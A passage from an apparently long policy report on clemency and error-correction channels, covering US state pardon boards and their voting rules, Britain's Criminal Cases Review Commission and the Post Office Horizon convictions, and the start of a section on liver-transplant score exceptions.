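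Barkow now worries that Trump's successor will avoid clemency altogether for fear of being accused of favouritism. She suggests that Congress create ways to expunge federal convictions without relying on the president. Tony Broxton, a former fire department bookkeeper in Florida, is one person who might benefit. He stole more than $200,000 in government benefits, served his probation and house arrest, and repaid all of it. He first asked for a pardon during Trump's first term, was refused in 2023 and applied again. When ProPublica spoke to him in 2025, he was checking the status of his case every day.

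## Pardon boards in the states: voting rules, appointments and removals

Most American states already have something like the commission that Osler and Barkow proposed for the federal government. In *Clemency*, Osler sorts the states into three groups, following a 2012 survey by Margaret Colgate Love, a former federal pardon attorney. In six states, an independent board makes almost all the decisions. In 21, the governor shares the power with a board or, in Rhode Island, with the state senate. In the other 23, the governor decides alone, although 18 of those states have a board that investigates cases and gives advice.

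### Who has the last word

South Carolina's board decides every case except death sentences, which the governor decides. The governor appoints its seven members for six-year terms, one from each congressional district. In 2016 they included a nurse, an engineer, a Methodist minister and a car broker who was also a fitness trainer. Love found that the board granted about 300 pardons a year.

Nevada also lets a board decide, but its nine members are the governor, the attorney general and the seven justices of the state supreme court. According to *'Is mercy fitting?'* (Mueller, 2026), the governor could veto the board's grants until voters abolished the veto in 2020. A grant needs five votes however many members attend, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

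In Delaware the governor can grant a pardon only after a majority of a five-member board has recommended it in writing. The attorney general, the state's chief prosecutor, does not sit on the board. *Delaware Statistical Information on Pardons/Commutations* (2026) shows that in 2025 the board heard 372 pardon petitions and recommended 330. The governor granted 353, including some left over from earlier years, and refused 10.

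Commutations are much harder to get there than pardons. From 2021 to 2025 the board recommended 92 percent of the pardon petitions it heard and 14 percent of the commutation petitions. Board members probably worry more about releasing the wrong prisoner, which the public will blame them for, than about pardoning someone who is already free.

Washington State's board takes petitions "in extraordinary cases" and makes recommendations that the governor can ignore (Washington State Legislature, *RCW 9.94A.885 Clemency and pardons board*). It publishes a table of petitions with its own vote beside the governor's action, so anyone can count how often the governor disagrees. Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, also has an advisory board, which is new. *12 Prisoners Make Their Cases to Wisconsin’s New Commutation Board* (Zufall and Kennard, 2026) covered its first applicants in August.

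### Counting refusals in Washington

Jay Inslee, who was governor from 2013 to January 2025, usually followed the board. The Washington State Clemency and Pardons Board's *Governor Inslee Clemency & Pardons Board* (2025) lists well over a hundred grants and only ten denials of petitions that the board had supported. Six of the ten had won a 4-0 vote, and Inslee later granted one of those six. One prisoner won unanimous support in 2012 and 2015, and Inslee refused him both times. Inslee also granted one commutation that the board had opposed 4-1.

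His successor, Bob Ferguson, has disagreed with the board far more often. The Washington State Clemency and Pardons Board's *Clemency and Pardons Board Status Table* (2026) shows that by 10 June 2026 he had acted on 23 petitions that the board supported and denied 15 of them. He granted eight of the 14 pardons and none of the nine commutations. Five of the denied petitions had won a 4-0 vote, bringing the total of such denials under the two governors to 11, and three more had won 5-0. Ferguson also denied all 20 petitions that the board opposed. Another 20 that it supported were still waiting for an answer, one of them since March 2022. In September, Clark's *Washington governor faces criticism for clemency denials* (2026) reported that he had still rejected everyone the board recommended for commutation.

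One of them was Claude Price. The Daily Chronicle's *Gov. Ferguson’s board tells him to let people out of prison* (2026) reports that in 1997 he stole a gun and a truck, then chased two witnesses and shot at them. The board voted 4-0 in his favor.

Travis Comeslast's case was harder. In 1996, when he was 20, he murdered a man and robbed the man's wife in front of their baby. KIRO 7 reported that the board voted 2-1 against him in December 2025, then 3-1 for him in March. One member said that Comeslast had taken responsibility without excuses and that his sentence "no longer serves the interest of justice". According to the Spokesman-Review's *Convicted killer in 1996 Spokane murder denied clemency by governor*, Ferguson's lawyer replied that Comeslast had not shown that "the interests of justice" required a commutation. The victim's widow had opposed his release, saying that each new petition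 made the family relive the murder.

The board explained what had changed since the crime, and the reply, as quoted, only states the opposite conclusion. Ferguson may have had good reasons in every case, but neither a future petitioner nor the board can learn from the reply what would persuade him.

### One vote in five

Pennsylvania's governor, like Delaware's, needs the board's recommendation to grant clemency. The board has five members, including the lieutenant governor, who chairs it, and the attorney general. Until the 1990s three votes were enough. The Appeal recounts that in 1994 Reginald McFadden killed two people and raped a third, two years after winning a commutation of his life sentence. The board had supported his commutation 4-1. In 1997 the state amended its constitution so that a prisoner serving life needs all five votes. Pardons and other commutations still need three.

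Suppose each of five members favours a case with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five favour it is 33 percent (0.8⁵), while the chance of exactly four votes is 41 percent and of exactly three, 20 percent. A majority rule would therefore grant the case 94 percent of the time, and a rule requiring at least four votes would grant it 74 percent of the time. John Fetterman supported this 4-1 rule when he chaired Pennsylvania's board, according to the Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Board of Pardons Recommends Record Number of Commutations*.

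However, it is unrealistic to assume that members vote independently, because they read the same file, hear the same witnesses, worry about the same press coverage and usually talk before they vote. In Washington's table, members voted yes about 65 percent of the time. If they had voted independently, they would have been unanimous on about 10 of the 63 petitions the board decided. They were actually unanimous on 43, leaving out abstentions. If members always agreed, a case with an 80 percent chance of winning each member's vote would have an 80 percent chance of success under any voting rule. So its true chance under a unanimity rule lies somewhere between 33 and 80 percent.

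Members also differ in how severe they are, and under a unanimity rule the harshest member more or less sets the policy. If four members each have a 0.8 chance of voting yes and the fifth has a 0.1 chance, a majority rule still grants the case 83 percent of the time, but a unanimity rule grants it 4 percent of the time.

Josh Shapiro, now Pennsylvania's governor, had this power as attorney general. In December 2017 he cast the only vote against William Smith, an ailing 76-year-old, although he later changed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sisters begged the Board of Pardons to free their brother's killer* (2018) describes another case, in which two women travelled to the capitol to support Craig Datesman, who had killed their brother. A majority of the board voted for Datesman, but he stayed in prison. He told the newspaper that he was "at the whim of one person".

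This table combines long-run figures from the 2023 and 2025 versions of the Pennsylvania Board of Pardons' *Commutation of Life Sentences*. The 2025 version runs to 5 December 2025.

| Governor | Votes needed | Life cases heard | Recommended | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapp, 1971–79 | 3 | 733 | 267 | 251 |
| Thornburgh, 1979–87 | 3 | 375 | 75 | 7 |
| Casey, 1987–95 | 3 | 249 | 118 | 27 |
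| Ridge, 1995–2001 | 3, then 5 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Schweiker, 2001–03 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rendell, 2003–11 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Corbett, 2011–15 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf, 2015–23 | 5 | 114 | 55 | 55 |
| Shapiro, since 2023 | 5 | 46 | 15 | 15 |

Commutations of life sentences fell sharply well before the unanimity rule. Governor Richard Thornburgh granted only 7 of the 75 that the board sent him, so the governor was the obstacle then. After 1997 the board almost stopped hearing these cases, but governors have since granted every commutation that reached them. A unanimous recommendation gives a governor political cover, and the board's most reluctant member has already made the hard decision.

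The number of life commutations also rose again without a change in the voting rule. According to Spotlight PA (2024), Tom Wolf granted only five in his first term. He then chose Fetterman as his running mate, and as chair Fetterman pressed the board to recommend more. Fetterman also simplified the application form and eliminated the fee. Who sits on the board and how easy it is to apply can evidently matter as much as the number of votes required.

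The same board recommends pardons far more often than life commutations. In 2023 and 2024 the Pennsylvania Board of Pardons recommended 81 percent of the pardon cases it decided, which require a majority vote, and 42 percent of the life cases, which require a unanimous one. The voting rule can't explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of case are very different, and Delaware has a wider gap with a majority rule for both. A bill backed by the Pennsylvania Lieutenant Governor's Office would return life cases to a majority vote.

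Minnesota dropped its unanimity rule in 2023. Its board consists of the governor, the attorney general and the chief justice. All three had to agree before then, but now the governor and one other member are enough. If we again assume that each member has a 0.8 probability of voting yes and that the votes are independent, which is doubtful, the chance of a grant rises from 51 to 77 percent.

The legislature also created a nine-member commission to hear cases first and advise the board. *A look at Minnesota’s new Clemency Review Commission*, by American Experiment, a group critical of the reform, gives the 2025 results. The commission received 302 pardon requests, held hearings on 145 and recommended 128, and the board granted 95 percent of those. The commission also recommended 10 of 99 commutation requests, and the board granted nine. In 2021, under the old system, the board granted one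 of 93 commutation requests. Because the voting rule changed when the commission was created, nobody can tell which of the two produced the increase.

The commission filters out most requests before the board sees them, so even a careful board would agree with most of its recommendations. American Experiment worries about this high rate of agreement because it considers the commission activist. The board did reject the request of Adrian Riley, whom a jury convicted of three murders, after the commission recommended him 5-2 even though he still refused to accept responsibility. The attorney general stood aside because of a connection to Riley's original defence, so the two remaining members both had to agree to grant the request, and both voted against it.

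### Pressing and replacing the members

Connecticut's board decides cases without the governor. In 2021 it relaxed its standards for commutations, and grants rose sharply. After Republican legislators protested, the Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, replaced the board's chair in 2023. The new chair required "exceptional and compelling circumstances" for a commutation, and commutations then "slowed to a trickle", according to *When Mercy Discriminates*.

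Lamont had no legal power to overturn the board's decisions, but he could control the results by choosing the chair. Nora Pell's city could likewise give a panel full authority over exceptions to its housing formula and still control the results, if the housing department could replace the chair whenever the panel granted too many exceptions. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would make that harder. It would also protect a chair with bad judgment, so the city would need another way to correct the panel, such as a public change to its criteria.

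In Nevada, the pressure falls on members who want another office. Attorney General Aaron Ford ran for governor in 2026 against the incumbent, Joe Lombardo, who also sits on the board. Television advertisements accused Ford of voting "to go easy on murderers, 30 times". Mueller checked the records and found that 27 of those 30 applications received more than the five votes they needed, Ford's vote was decisive in two, and one failed. Ford and Lombardo agreed on 210 of about 240 applications over eight years.

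Few voters could have checked this themselves. Nevada's board posts audio recordings of meetings that often last four or five hours, but no written minutes or vote counts. A court reporting agency quoted Mueller's newsroom $17,934 for 21 transcripts, before a media discount. Pennsylvania's board doesn't publish roll calls either, and Spotlight PA had to use public-records requests to get 25 years of votes (NewtownPANow, 2025). Keeping individual votes obscure mostly stops the public from putting attacks on members in context. It doesn't protect members from those attacks, because a campaign can afford to find the votes.

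Ford had also put a prisoner, Norman Smith, on the board's agenda at the request of Smith's mother, who has political connections. Ford said he thought one of Smith's sentences was disproportionate and that he hadn't promised a vote. He missed the hearing and later said he would have voted against relief, but Smith still got a hearing through access to the attorney general that most prisoners' mothers don't have.

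Several states gave clemency power to boards because governors had abused it. Georgia moved clemency from the governor to an independent board in 1943, after a scandal over the sale of pardons under Governor E. D. Rivers. Texas amended its constitution in 1936, following accusations that Governor Miriam Ferguson and her husband had sold pardons in the 1920s, and its governor now needs a board's recommendation for most grants. Bribing several board members costs more and is riskier than bribing one governor. But a board offers less protection against legal pressure aimed at all its members at once, as happened in Connecticut.

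### Deciding together or in turn

Osler's main argument is about how reviewers work with each other. In the federal system, he counts seven people or offices that examine a petition one after another. If each of them could stop it, and each passed it on with probability 0.8, only 21 percent of petitions would get through. That is a unanimity rule with seven members who never meet. (It overstates the problem somewhat, since senior officials can overrule junior ones.)

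Board members have to settle their disagreements when they decide a case. Matthew Denn, who chaired Delaware's board as lieutenant governor, wrote that its members disagreed about whether an applicant's practical need for a pardon, such as getting a job, should carry much weight. Reviewers who consider petitions one after another may have the same disagreement without discovering it, and each will reject the petitions that fail their own test.

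Some evidence suggests that independent boards lead to more pardons. Five of the six states with independent boards are among the 14 that Love identified as granting pardons frequently and regularly, and the sixth, Utah, gets only three to five requests a year. Osler points out that boards of some kind play a significant role in all 14 states, but this is weaker evidence because, by Love's count, about 44 of the 50 states have one. States that favor clemency may also be more willing to take the pardon power away from the governor, in which case the boards would be a result of the generosity and not its cause.

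Hearings can change minds. Aaron Ford came to a meeting in June 2026 as an "absolute no" on Montrail Smith because he feared that Smith still had ties to gangs. Testimony persuaded him that this was no longer a concern, and the board commuted Smith's sentences 6-2. Ford says he asks in each case what justice requires and then whether mercy is fitting, the order Tasioulas recommends.

Osler's best example is the Presidential Clemency Board, which Gerald Ford set up in 1974 for people who had evaded the Vietnam draft or deserted. It had one year to finish its work. Ford chose members who disagreed about the war, including a former senator who had criticised it, a Marine general, a civil rights lawyer and the president of a Catholic university. As the number of applications grew, the board expanded from nine members to 18.

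The board treated any letter or phone call expressing interest as a provisional application. Applicants then filled in a form with only the details staff needed to find their records. A staff member wrote a summary of the case and mailed it to the applicant, who could comment on it before a panel of three or four board members met to decide. The chance to comment might have helped Clarence Aaron, who could not correct what the federal pardon office told the White House about him.

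To keep its panels consistent, the board circulated an internal bulletin on recurring issues. In 1975 it was also using a computer program developed by NASA to compare decisions with the board's own precedents. The program flagged unusual results, at a cost of $5 a case, but people still made the decisions, and staff could refer flagged cases to the full board.

The board recommended relief for 14,514 of the 21,729 eligible people who applied. But the programme was meant for about 113,000 people, so fewer than one in five applied, even though the first step was so easy. The board had two advantages that most boards lack. Its cases were all draft and military absence offences, so one decision was a useful guide to the next, and a president who wanted the programme to succeed was waiting for the results.

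### Who receives mercy

Boards do not remove the racial disparities described earlier, which the thirty-nine-state study found across many different systems. In Mississippi, Governor Haley Barbour granted clemency to 221 people, of whom 64 percent were white and 31 percent were Black, while the state's prison population was 34 percent white and 65 percent Black. But prisoners are not the same group as applicants, because many people who seek pardons have already left prison. A proper comparison needs data on the race of every applicant, which states often fail to collect.

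Part of the disparity comes from criteria that seem reasonable. The federal study by Pace and colleagues found that steady employment, charitable activity, a lawyer's help and a probation officer's support were all associated with successful applications. *When Mercy Discriminates* argues that wealth and structural inequality make several of these easier for white applicants to show. It proposes looking for criteria that serve the same purpose with less bias. For example, a board that values steady employment because it predicts less crime could give weight to age, since older people also reoffend less.

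Death sentences are an exception to the pattern. Studies of cases since 1972 have not found that white prisoners are more likely to receive clemency, and some have found that Black prisoners are. This may be because prosecutors and juries treat Black defendants more harshly, so that the average Black prisoner on death row committed a less serious crime than the average white prisoner there. If so, equal grant rates would not show that the system was fair, because clemency would be correcting only part of the earlier bias.

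Connecticut's experience supports the same conclusion. Nearly two-thirds of the people who received commutations under the looser 2021 policy were Black. The stricter standard that replaced it did not mention race, but it cut off relief from long sentences that fall disproportionately on people of colour.

### How little the courts require

Federal courts offer little help to a prisoner who thinks a board has treated him badly. *Connecticut Board of Pardons v. Dumschat* (1981) concerned a man serving life for murder, whose petitions the board had rejected without explanation. At least three-quarters of Connecticut's life prisoners had eventually won some relief from the board, and lower courts held that this created an expectation the Constitution protects. The US Supreme Court disagreed, saying that a prisoner had no more than a "unilateral hope" of commutation, however often the board had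 granted relief, so the board owed him no reasons.

In *Ohio Adult Parole Authority v. Woodard* (1998), a man on death row complained of short notice and of a rule that kept his lawyer out of his clemency interview. He lost too, but five justices thought that some minimal protection applies when a life is at stake. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave two examples of possible violations: an official deciding by coin flip, and a state arbitrarily denying a prisoner any access to the clemency process. Almost any actual procedure would pass that test, even one in which an official reads a petition and refuses it for a poor reason.

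Courts have stayed out of clemency decisions largely because the power belongs to the executive, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Clemency*. This leaves governors free to grant clemency widely or refuse it. On 5 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom commuted the death sentences of all 548 people on California's death row, the largest grant of its kind in American history.

Any duty to explain a decision must therefore come from state law or the board itself. Delaware's constitution requires its board to file its reasons "at length", but only when it recommends a grant.

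## Britain's review commission and the Post Office computer convictions

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) investigates possible wrongful convictions and sentences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland after ordinary appeals have failed. It can send a case back to an appeal court, but it can't free anyone itself. Its job is narrower than that of American pardon boards, which can recommend or grant relief even when the courts made no mistake, so this report treats it as part of an appeal system rather than a clemency channel.

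### Out of the minister's office

Before 1997, according to The Independent, a prisoner who had lost an appeal could only ask a minister for help. In England and Wales this was the Home Secretary, who could refer a case to the Court of Appeal but seldom did. He was also responsible for the police, so each referral suggested that they might have made a mistake. The US Justice Department has the same conflict of interest in its clemency role.

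The case of the Birmingham Six discredited this arrangement. A jury convicted the six men in 1975 of bombing two pubs. The Home Secretary referred their case in 1987, the court rejected their appeal, and they stayed in prison until the court cleared them on 14 March 1991. According to the Law Gazette, the government announced a royal commission on criminal justice the same day. The commission's members concluded that the Home Secretary's role was incompatible with the separation of powers and recommended an independent body. Parliament created the CCRC in 1995, and it began work in April 1997.

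But the minister was only partly to blame. He referred the Birmingham Six's case to the court, which kept them in prison for three more years. The reform gave the search for wrongful convictions to a new body but left the final decision with the judges.

The CCRC has much stronger investigative powers than the ministers Bentham criticised. It can obtain material from any public body, ask a court for material held by a private body, and require the appointment of an investigating officer (CCRC, *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*, 2026). Staff investigate cases, and commissioners appointed by royal warrant decide them. There have been 16 commissioners since May 2026, according to the CCRC's *Criminal Cases Review Commission welcomes six more Commissioners* (2026). At least three must consider a case before the CCRC can refer it, but a single commissioner can refuse to refer it.

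The CCRC can do little about a lawful sentence that now looks unjust. From 2005, English judges could impose "imprisonment for public protection", which had no fixed end date. Parliament abolished it in 2012 but, like the US Congress when it changed the cocaine laws, did not help people already in prison. The CCRC cannot refer one of these sentences merely because Parliament abolished them, but it can if the judge made a legal error. The Court of Appeal has recently quashed several because judges gave too little weight to the offender's youth and immaturity, so in August 2025 the CCRC started a project to look for similar cases. Almost 150 people had applied by March 2026. This argument will not help a prisoner sentenced in middle age, though he may have served just as long beyond his minimum term.

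### Predicting the court

The CCRC may refer a conviction only if it sees a "real possibility" that the appeal court would not uphold it. That possibility must normally rest on evidence or an argument that nobody raised at the trial or in an earlier appeal. In a 1999 ruling, Lord Bingham explained that a real possibility is more than a bare one but can be less than a probability, so the CCRC can refer a case even when it expects the appeal to fail.

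The test still makes the CCRC's referrals depend on how it expects the court to rule. Suppose the judges usually quash convictions when new DNA evidence points to someone else, but almost never when the complaint is that the jury believed a weak witness. The CCRC will refer the first kind of case and refuse the second, even if its commissioners think the second applicant is innocent. The judges then see few cases of the second kind and have little occasion to reconsider their approach, which makes the CCRC's prediction look correct.

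There is some evidence that this happens. Referrals fell to 12 in 2016–17 and rose only to 19 the next year, out of 1,439 applications. The CCRC partly blamed the drop on its low success rate in the Court of Appeal, according to The Justice Gap's *Miscarriage watchdog blames drop in referrals on ‘low success rate’*. The Justice Gap also reported that a parliamentary group's inquiry, the Westminster Commission, later found that the test had made the CCRC "too deferential" to the court. The inquiry proposed letting the CCRC refer any conviction that it thinks may be unsafe.

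The long-run figures are consistent with caution but do not prove it. The CCRC's *Facts and figures* lists 32,360 applications and 848 referrals from April 1997 to September 2024, or about one referral for every 38 applications. Courts decided 817 of the referred cases, and 590 of those appeals, or 72 percent, succeeded. That is a high rate for a test that allows referral when an appeal has a less-than-even chance. But the average could be high because many cases were near certainties, so it is little evidence of how the CCRC treats doubtful ones. Including later years, the CCRC has received about 35,000 applications and made more than 900 referrals, and a little over 600 appeals have succeeded.

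In 2025–26 the commission received a record 1,841 applications and made 45 referrals, and courts allowed 22 of the 28 appeals they decided. Of the applicants, 41 percent had not yet used their ordinary right of appeal or never had one, and fewer than 7 percent had a lawyer. Applicants can ask a court to review a refusal, but no court has given permission for such a challenge to proceed for six years running.

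### Three applications from Andrew Malkinson

In 2004 a jury convicted Andrew Malkinson of a rape in Greater Manchester. The case depended on eyewitness identification, and no forensic evidence linked him to the attack. The judge sentenced him to life with a minimum of seven years. He served 17, because he would not admit to a crime he had not committed. (Pardon boards that look for remorse have the same difficulty with innocent people.)

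By 2007 scientists had found another man's DNA in saliva on the victim's clothing. Malkinson applied to the CCRC in 2009. The commission knew about this result but did not order further tests or obtain the full police file, and in 2012 it refused to refer his case to the Court of Appeal. Its staff thought new DNA results were unlikely to persuade the court, given the eyewitnesses, and they also mentioned the cost in their notes.

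That prediction soon looked much worse, because in December 2013 the Court of Appeal quashed Victor Nealon's conviction for attempted rape after tests found an unknown man's DNA on the victim's clothes. The CCRC had turned Nealon down twice. It now had good reason to review its other refusals, but it has since found no record of such a review and concluded that none took place. It rejected Malkinson's second application in 2020.

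His third application, in 2021, succeeded largely because of extensive work by the legal charity APPEAL, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. New tests linked the DNA to another man on the national database. The CCRC referred the case in January 2023, and the court quashed the convictions that July. The Independent reports that the CCRC came close to refusing even this one.

The barrister Chris Henley reviewed the CCRC's handling of Malkinson's case and found that it could have referred the case 14 years before Henley's report, according to The Justice Gap's *CCRC chair to go*. Malkinson left prison in December 2020, so the mistake probably kept him in prison for up to ten extra years and left him a convicted sex offender for several years after his release.

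CCRC staff applied the "real possibility" test before they investigated. They tried to predict how judges would react to evidence they had not gathered, then used that prediction as a reason not to gather it. The CCRC referred the case under the same test in 2023, so the test alone does not explain the mistake. Penney Lewis of the Law Commission, the official law reform body, similarly told The Justice Gap that the test could lead the CCRC to investigate "too narrowly". A different test would help, but a reviewer who misunderstands DNA evidence could still wrongly decide that a conviction is safe.

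Henley's nine recommendations deal mostly with these practical failures. Staff must now have annual DNA training, and anyone who decides not to obtain a police file must write down why. The CCRC is also reviewing its old rape and murder cases. It identified 5,695 from before 2016 and excluded just over half because nobody disputed who the attacker was. By March 2026 it had examined 728 of the remaining 2,553 and begun inquiries in 69. Three of those inquiries had produced new forensic evidence, some of it supporting the conviction. These applicants do not have to apply again or know that a new test exists.

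### New leaders and a first inspection

The Lord Chancellor began proceedings to remove the CCRC's chair, Helen Pitcher, when the Henley report came out in July 2024, according to the Law Gazette. Pitcher, who had taken office in 2018, six years after the first refusal, resigned in January 2025. Parliament's Justice Committee then said that the chief executive, Karen Kneller, should not stay either, according to the BBC's *Ex-victims commissioner to lead legal appeals body*. By July, Kneller had been replaced. Vera Baird, a former victims' commissioner, became interim chair in June 2025 and was told to review the whole organisation. The government has extended her term by a year from 9 December 2026, according to Solicitor News' *King approves further appointment for Dame Vera Baird as Interim CCRC Chair*.

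Baird found that nobody outside the CCRC had ever inspected its casework, so she commissioned an inspection from HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate (HMCPSI). Its July 2026 report made 34 recommendations. HMCPSI's *CCRC needs to significantly improve the assurance of its casework* says that staff reached sound conclusions in all 60 cases examined.

The inspection makes widespread error unlikely, but ruling out another case like Malkinson's would take a much larger or better-targeted sample. If the CCRC got 1 percent of its cases wrong, a random sample of 60 would still contain no mistakes 55 percent of the time (0.99⁶⁰). The CCRC completed 1,463 cases in 2025–26, so that error rate would mean about 15 wrong decisions a year.

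In February 2025, the Law Commission provisionally proposed replacing the "real possibility" test with one based on the CCRC's own view of whether a conviction may be unsafe. The CCRC might then refer more cases that judges reject, which would use up court time and raise false hopes. But some unsuccessful referrals would still be worthwhile, because a court that rejects one has to give its reasons in public. In December 2025, a justice minister expected the final recommendations by late 2026 (Davies-Jones, 2025, *Criminal Proceedings*).

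### How Horizon made shortfalls into crimes

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) was designed for cases like Andrew Malkinson's, each of which depends on its own evidence, but the Post Office scandal involved hundreds of convictions with the same flaw.

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was conventional software with no machine learning. It recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. The sub-postmaster, who ran the branch and was usually self-employed, then counted what was there. If the count was lower, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the standard contract made the sub-postmaster responsible for it (UK Parliament, 2024).

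The calculation was wrong whenever the records behind it were wrong. In one well-documented fault, at Dalmellington in Scotland, Horizon recorded a single £8,000 cash delivery four times. It then calculated that the branch should have £32,000 from the delivery, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short when no money was missing. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, although the Post Office long denied it.

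Prosecutors used Horizon's figures as proof that money had gone missing, and the courts that decided these cases usually accepted them. Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. On the Law Commission's advice, Parliament repealed this rule because it was hard to satisfy for complex systems and caused needless argument over reliable ones. Courts went back to presuming that a machine works unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

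The presumption that a machine was working properly is sensible for a speedometer, but it was badly suited to Horizon. A sub-postmaster had to produce evidence of a fault, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. The Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and, in most cases, the prosecutor. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. Someone who pleads guilty in a magistrates' court generally cannot appeal against the conviction, so for some of them the Criminal Cases Review Commission was the only route to an appeal.

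*Computer Weekly* was reporting on problems with Horizon by 2009. But the CCRC made its first Horizon referrals only in 2020, after the High Court ruled in a civil case in December 2019 that the system had serious faults. The Court of Appeal cleared 39 of 42 people in April 2021, but progress then slowed. More than 900 people had been convicted across the UK, but courts had quashed fewer than 100 convictions when Parliament took up the matter in 2024, according to Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little*. Most of the others had not appealed, even after the authorities wrote to invite them. Some were elderly or ill, and many did not want to deal with the courts or the Post Office again.

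### Quashing the convictions by statute

In January 2024, days after a television drama about the scandal, the government promised legislation. The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* became law on 24 May and quashed every conviction within its terms that day. Nobody had to apply. UK Government's *Post Office (Horizon) Convictions Quashed* (2024) and the notes to UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (2024) set out the criteria:

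- The Post Office or public prosecutors brought the case.
- The alleged offence took place between 1996 and 2018.
- The charge was theft, fraud, false accounting or something similar.
- The person ran or worked in a post office that was using Horizon, and the alleged offence was connected with its business.
- The Court of Appeal had not already considered the conviction.

The last criterion was meant to respect the court's judgments, but it had the perverse result that a sub-postmaster who had appealed and lost kept her conviction, while one with equally weak grounds who had never appealed was cleared. The Act also excluded people convicted in Scotland and people prosecuted by the Department for Work and Pensions, on the ground that the department's cases had other evidence. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law* called the Scottish exclusion arbitrary,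 since Horizon was just as unreliable there. The Scottish Parliament soon passed its own Act, and the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* describes its five conditions. Users of the Post Office's earlier accounting software still have to go through the CCRC, which referred three such cases in 2025–26.

Officials then had to check old and incomplete records to work out whom Parliament had cleared. They had assessed 459 people by the end of September 2024, according to the UK Government's *Quashed convictions management information* (2024). Two months later they had assessed 875, of whom 561 had at least one quashed conviction.

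### The constitutional objection

In Britain, courts decide whether someone is guilty. If Parliament can overrule them for sub-postmasters, a later majority could do the same for its political allies or act on public anger without hearing evidence. The 2024 Act also cleared some people who had stolen money, because nobody examined individual cases.

The government replied, in the explanatory notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, that the scandal was unparalleled and that the Act sets no constitutional precedent. The second claim is weak, because Parliament can't bind its successors and politicians who want to copy the Act will cite it regardless of the notes. The government's argument about the criteria is better. Officials are supposed to be able to apply them without judgment or discretion, so a minister cannot add a friend to the list or remove a critic. Trump's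 and Biden's grants to whole groups did not always have this safeguard. However, it also prevents officials from leaving out someone who was plainly guilty or including someone whose case narrowly misses the criteria.

The government dealt with guilty recipients at the compensation stage instead. To claim the fixed payment of £600,000, a person has to sign a statement that they did not commit the offence, and they could be prosecuted for fraud if it is false. The signed statement doesn't catch every liar, but it let Parliament clear people quickly while keeping some check on who gets paid.

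### When to correct a whole class

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. His ratio gives a rough way to judge the Act. About 800 Horizon convictions were still standing in early 2024. By Blackstone's ratio, quashing them all was better than leaving them all in place if at least 73 of the people convicted were innocent. The true number was almost certainly far higher. Even though people with strong cases were more likely to appeal, the 39 successes in 42 appeals suggest that most of the convictions were unsafe.

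The alternative was to continue case by case, but the courts had taken more than three years to quash fewer than 100 convictions. At that pace, the other 800 would have taken over 20 years. Examining each case more closely would often not have helped, because the best evidence that money was missing came from Horizon itself.

Class-wide relief is therefore better when one fault undermines most of the decisions, ordinary records show who was affected, and individual review is too slow or reaches too few people. Automated welfare debts calculated with the same faulty method could meet these conditions. Malkinson's case would not, since quashing every rape conviction that relied on eyewitnesses would free many rapists. For cases like his, the CCRC's search of old files is a better model, because the CCRC looks for everyone who might benefit but still decides each case on its own evidence.

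The harm that could come from including the wrong person also matters. Most of the sub-postmasters had finished their sentences long before 2024, so quashing their convictions released hardly anyone. Prisoners still serving sentences of imprisonment for public protection would be just as easy to define as a category, but some of them may be dangerous, which is a reason to resentence them individually.

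In Nora Pell's city, correcting the software's errors would disadvantage other applicants. If the housing office found that its software had recorded evictions against the wrong tenants for three years, it should rescore everyone without waiting for letters. But it could not give them all flats at once, and other people would already be living in some of the flats they should have had.

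## Exceptions to the scores that rank transplant patients

American transplant hospitals rank patients for donated livers by a formula, and a national board of doctors can raise a patient's place when the formula understates the danger she is in. The board is about as close as any existing institution comes to a clemency channel for automated decisions, though the formula is a short equation with no machine learning. It hears thousands of requests a year and answers most of them within a week. Its work is harder than a pardon board's because a liver that goes to one patient cannot go to another.

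### Three blood tests and a tumour

The score is called MELD, short for Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, or OPTN, sets the rules for American waiting lists, and it adopted MELD in 2002. Scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score means a greater risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, give the original formula:

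MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Suppose a man has a creatinine of 1.5, a bilirubin of 4.0 and an INR of 1.8. The three terms come to 3.9, 5.2 and 6.6. Adding the constant gives 22.1, which rounds to a score of 22.

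Now suppose he instead has early liver cancer, and his liver still works fairly well. His creatinine is 1.0, his bilirubin 1.2 and his INR 1.1, which gives him a score of 8. He would be near the bottom of the list, although while he waits the tumour may grow or spread until a transplant can no longer cure him. Cen and Raghavan call this problem partial observability, because the score doesn't take the tumour into account.

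Foutz (2022), in *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*, used national data to compare patients with scores below 15 between 2017 and 2019. Those with an exception for liver cancer died or became too sick for a transplant at a rate of 12.6 per 100 patient-years, compared with 6.7 for those without an exception.

OPTN added blood sodium to the formula in 2016. In July 2023 it switched to MELD 3.0, which also uses the patient's sex and level of albumin, a protein that the liver makes, but still has no term for a tumour.

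### Eleven boards with different standards

Until 2019, a hospital that thought a patient's score was too low applied to one of 11 regional boards. National policy specified extra points for some conditions, including many liver cancers, but left others to the boards' judgment. Most regions had written their own criteria, which OPTN calls "regional agreements".

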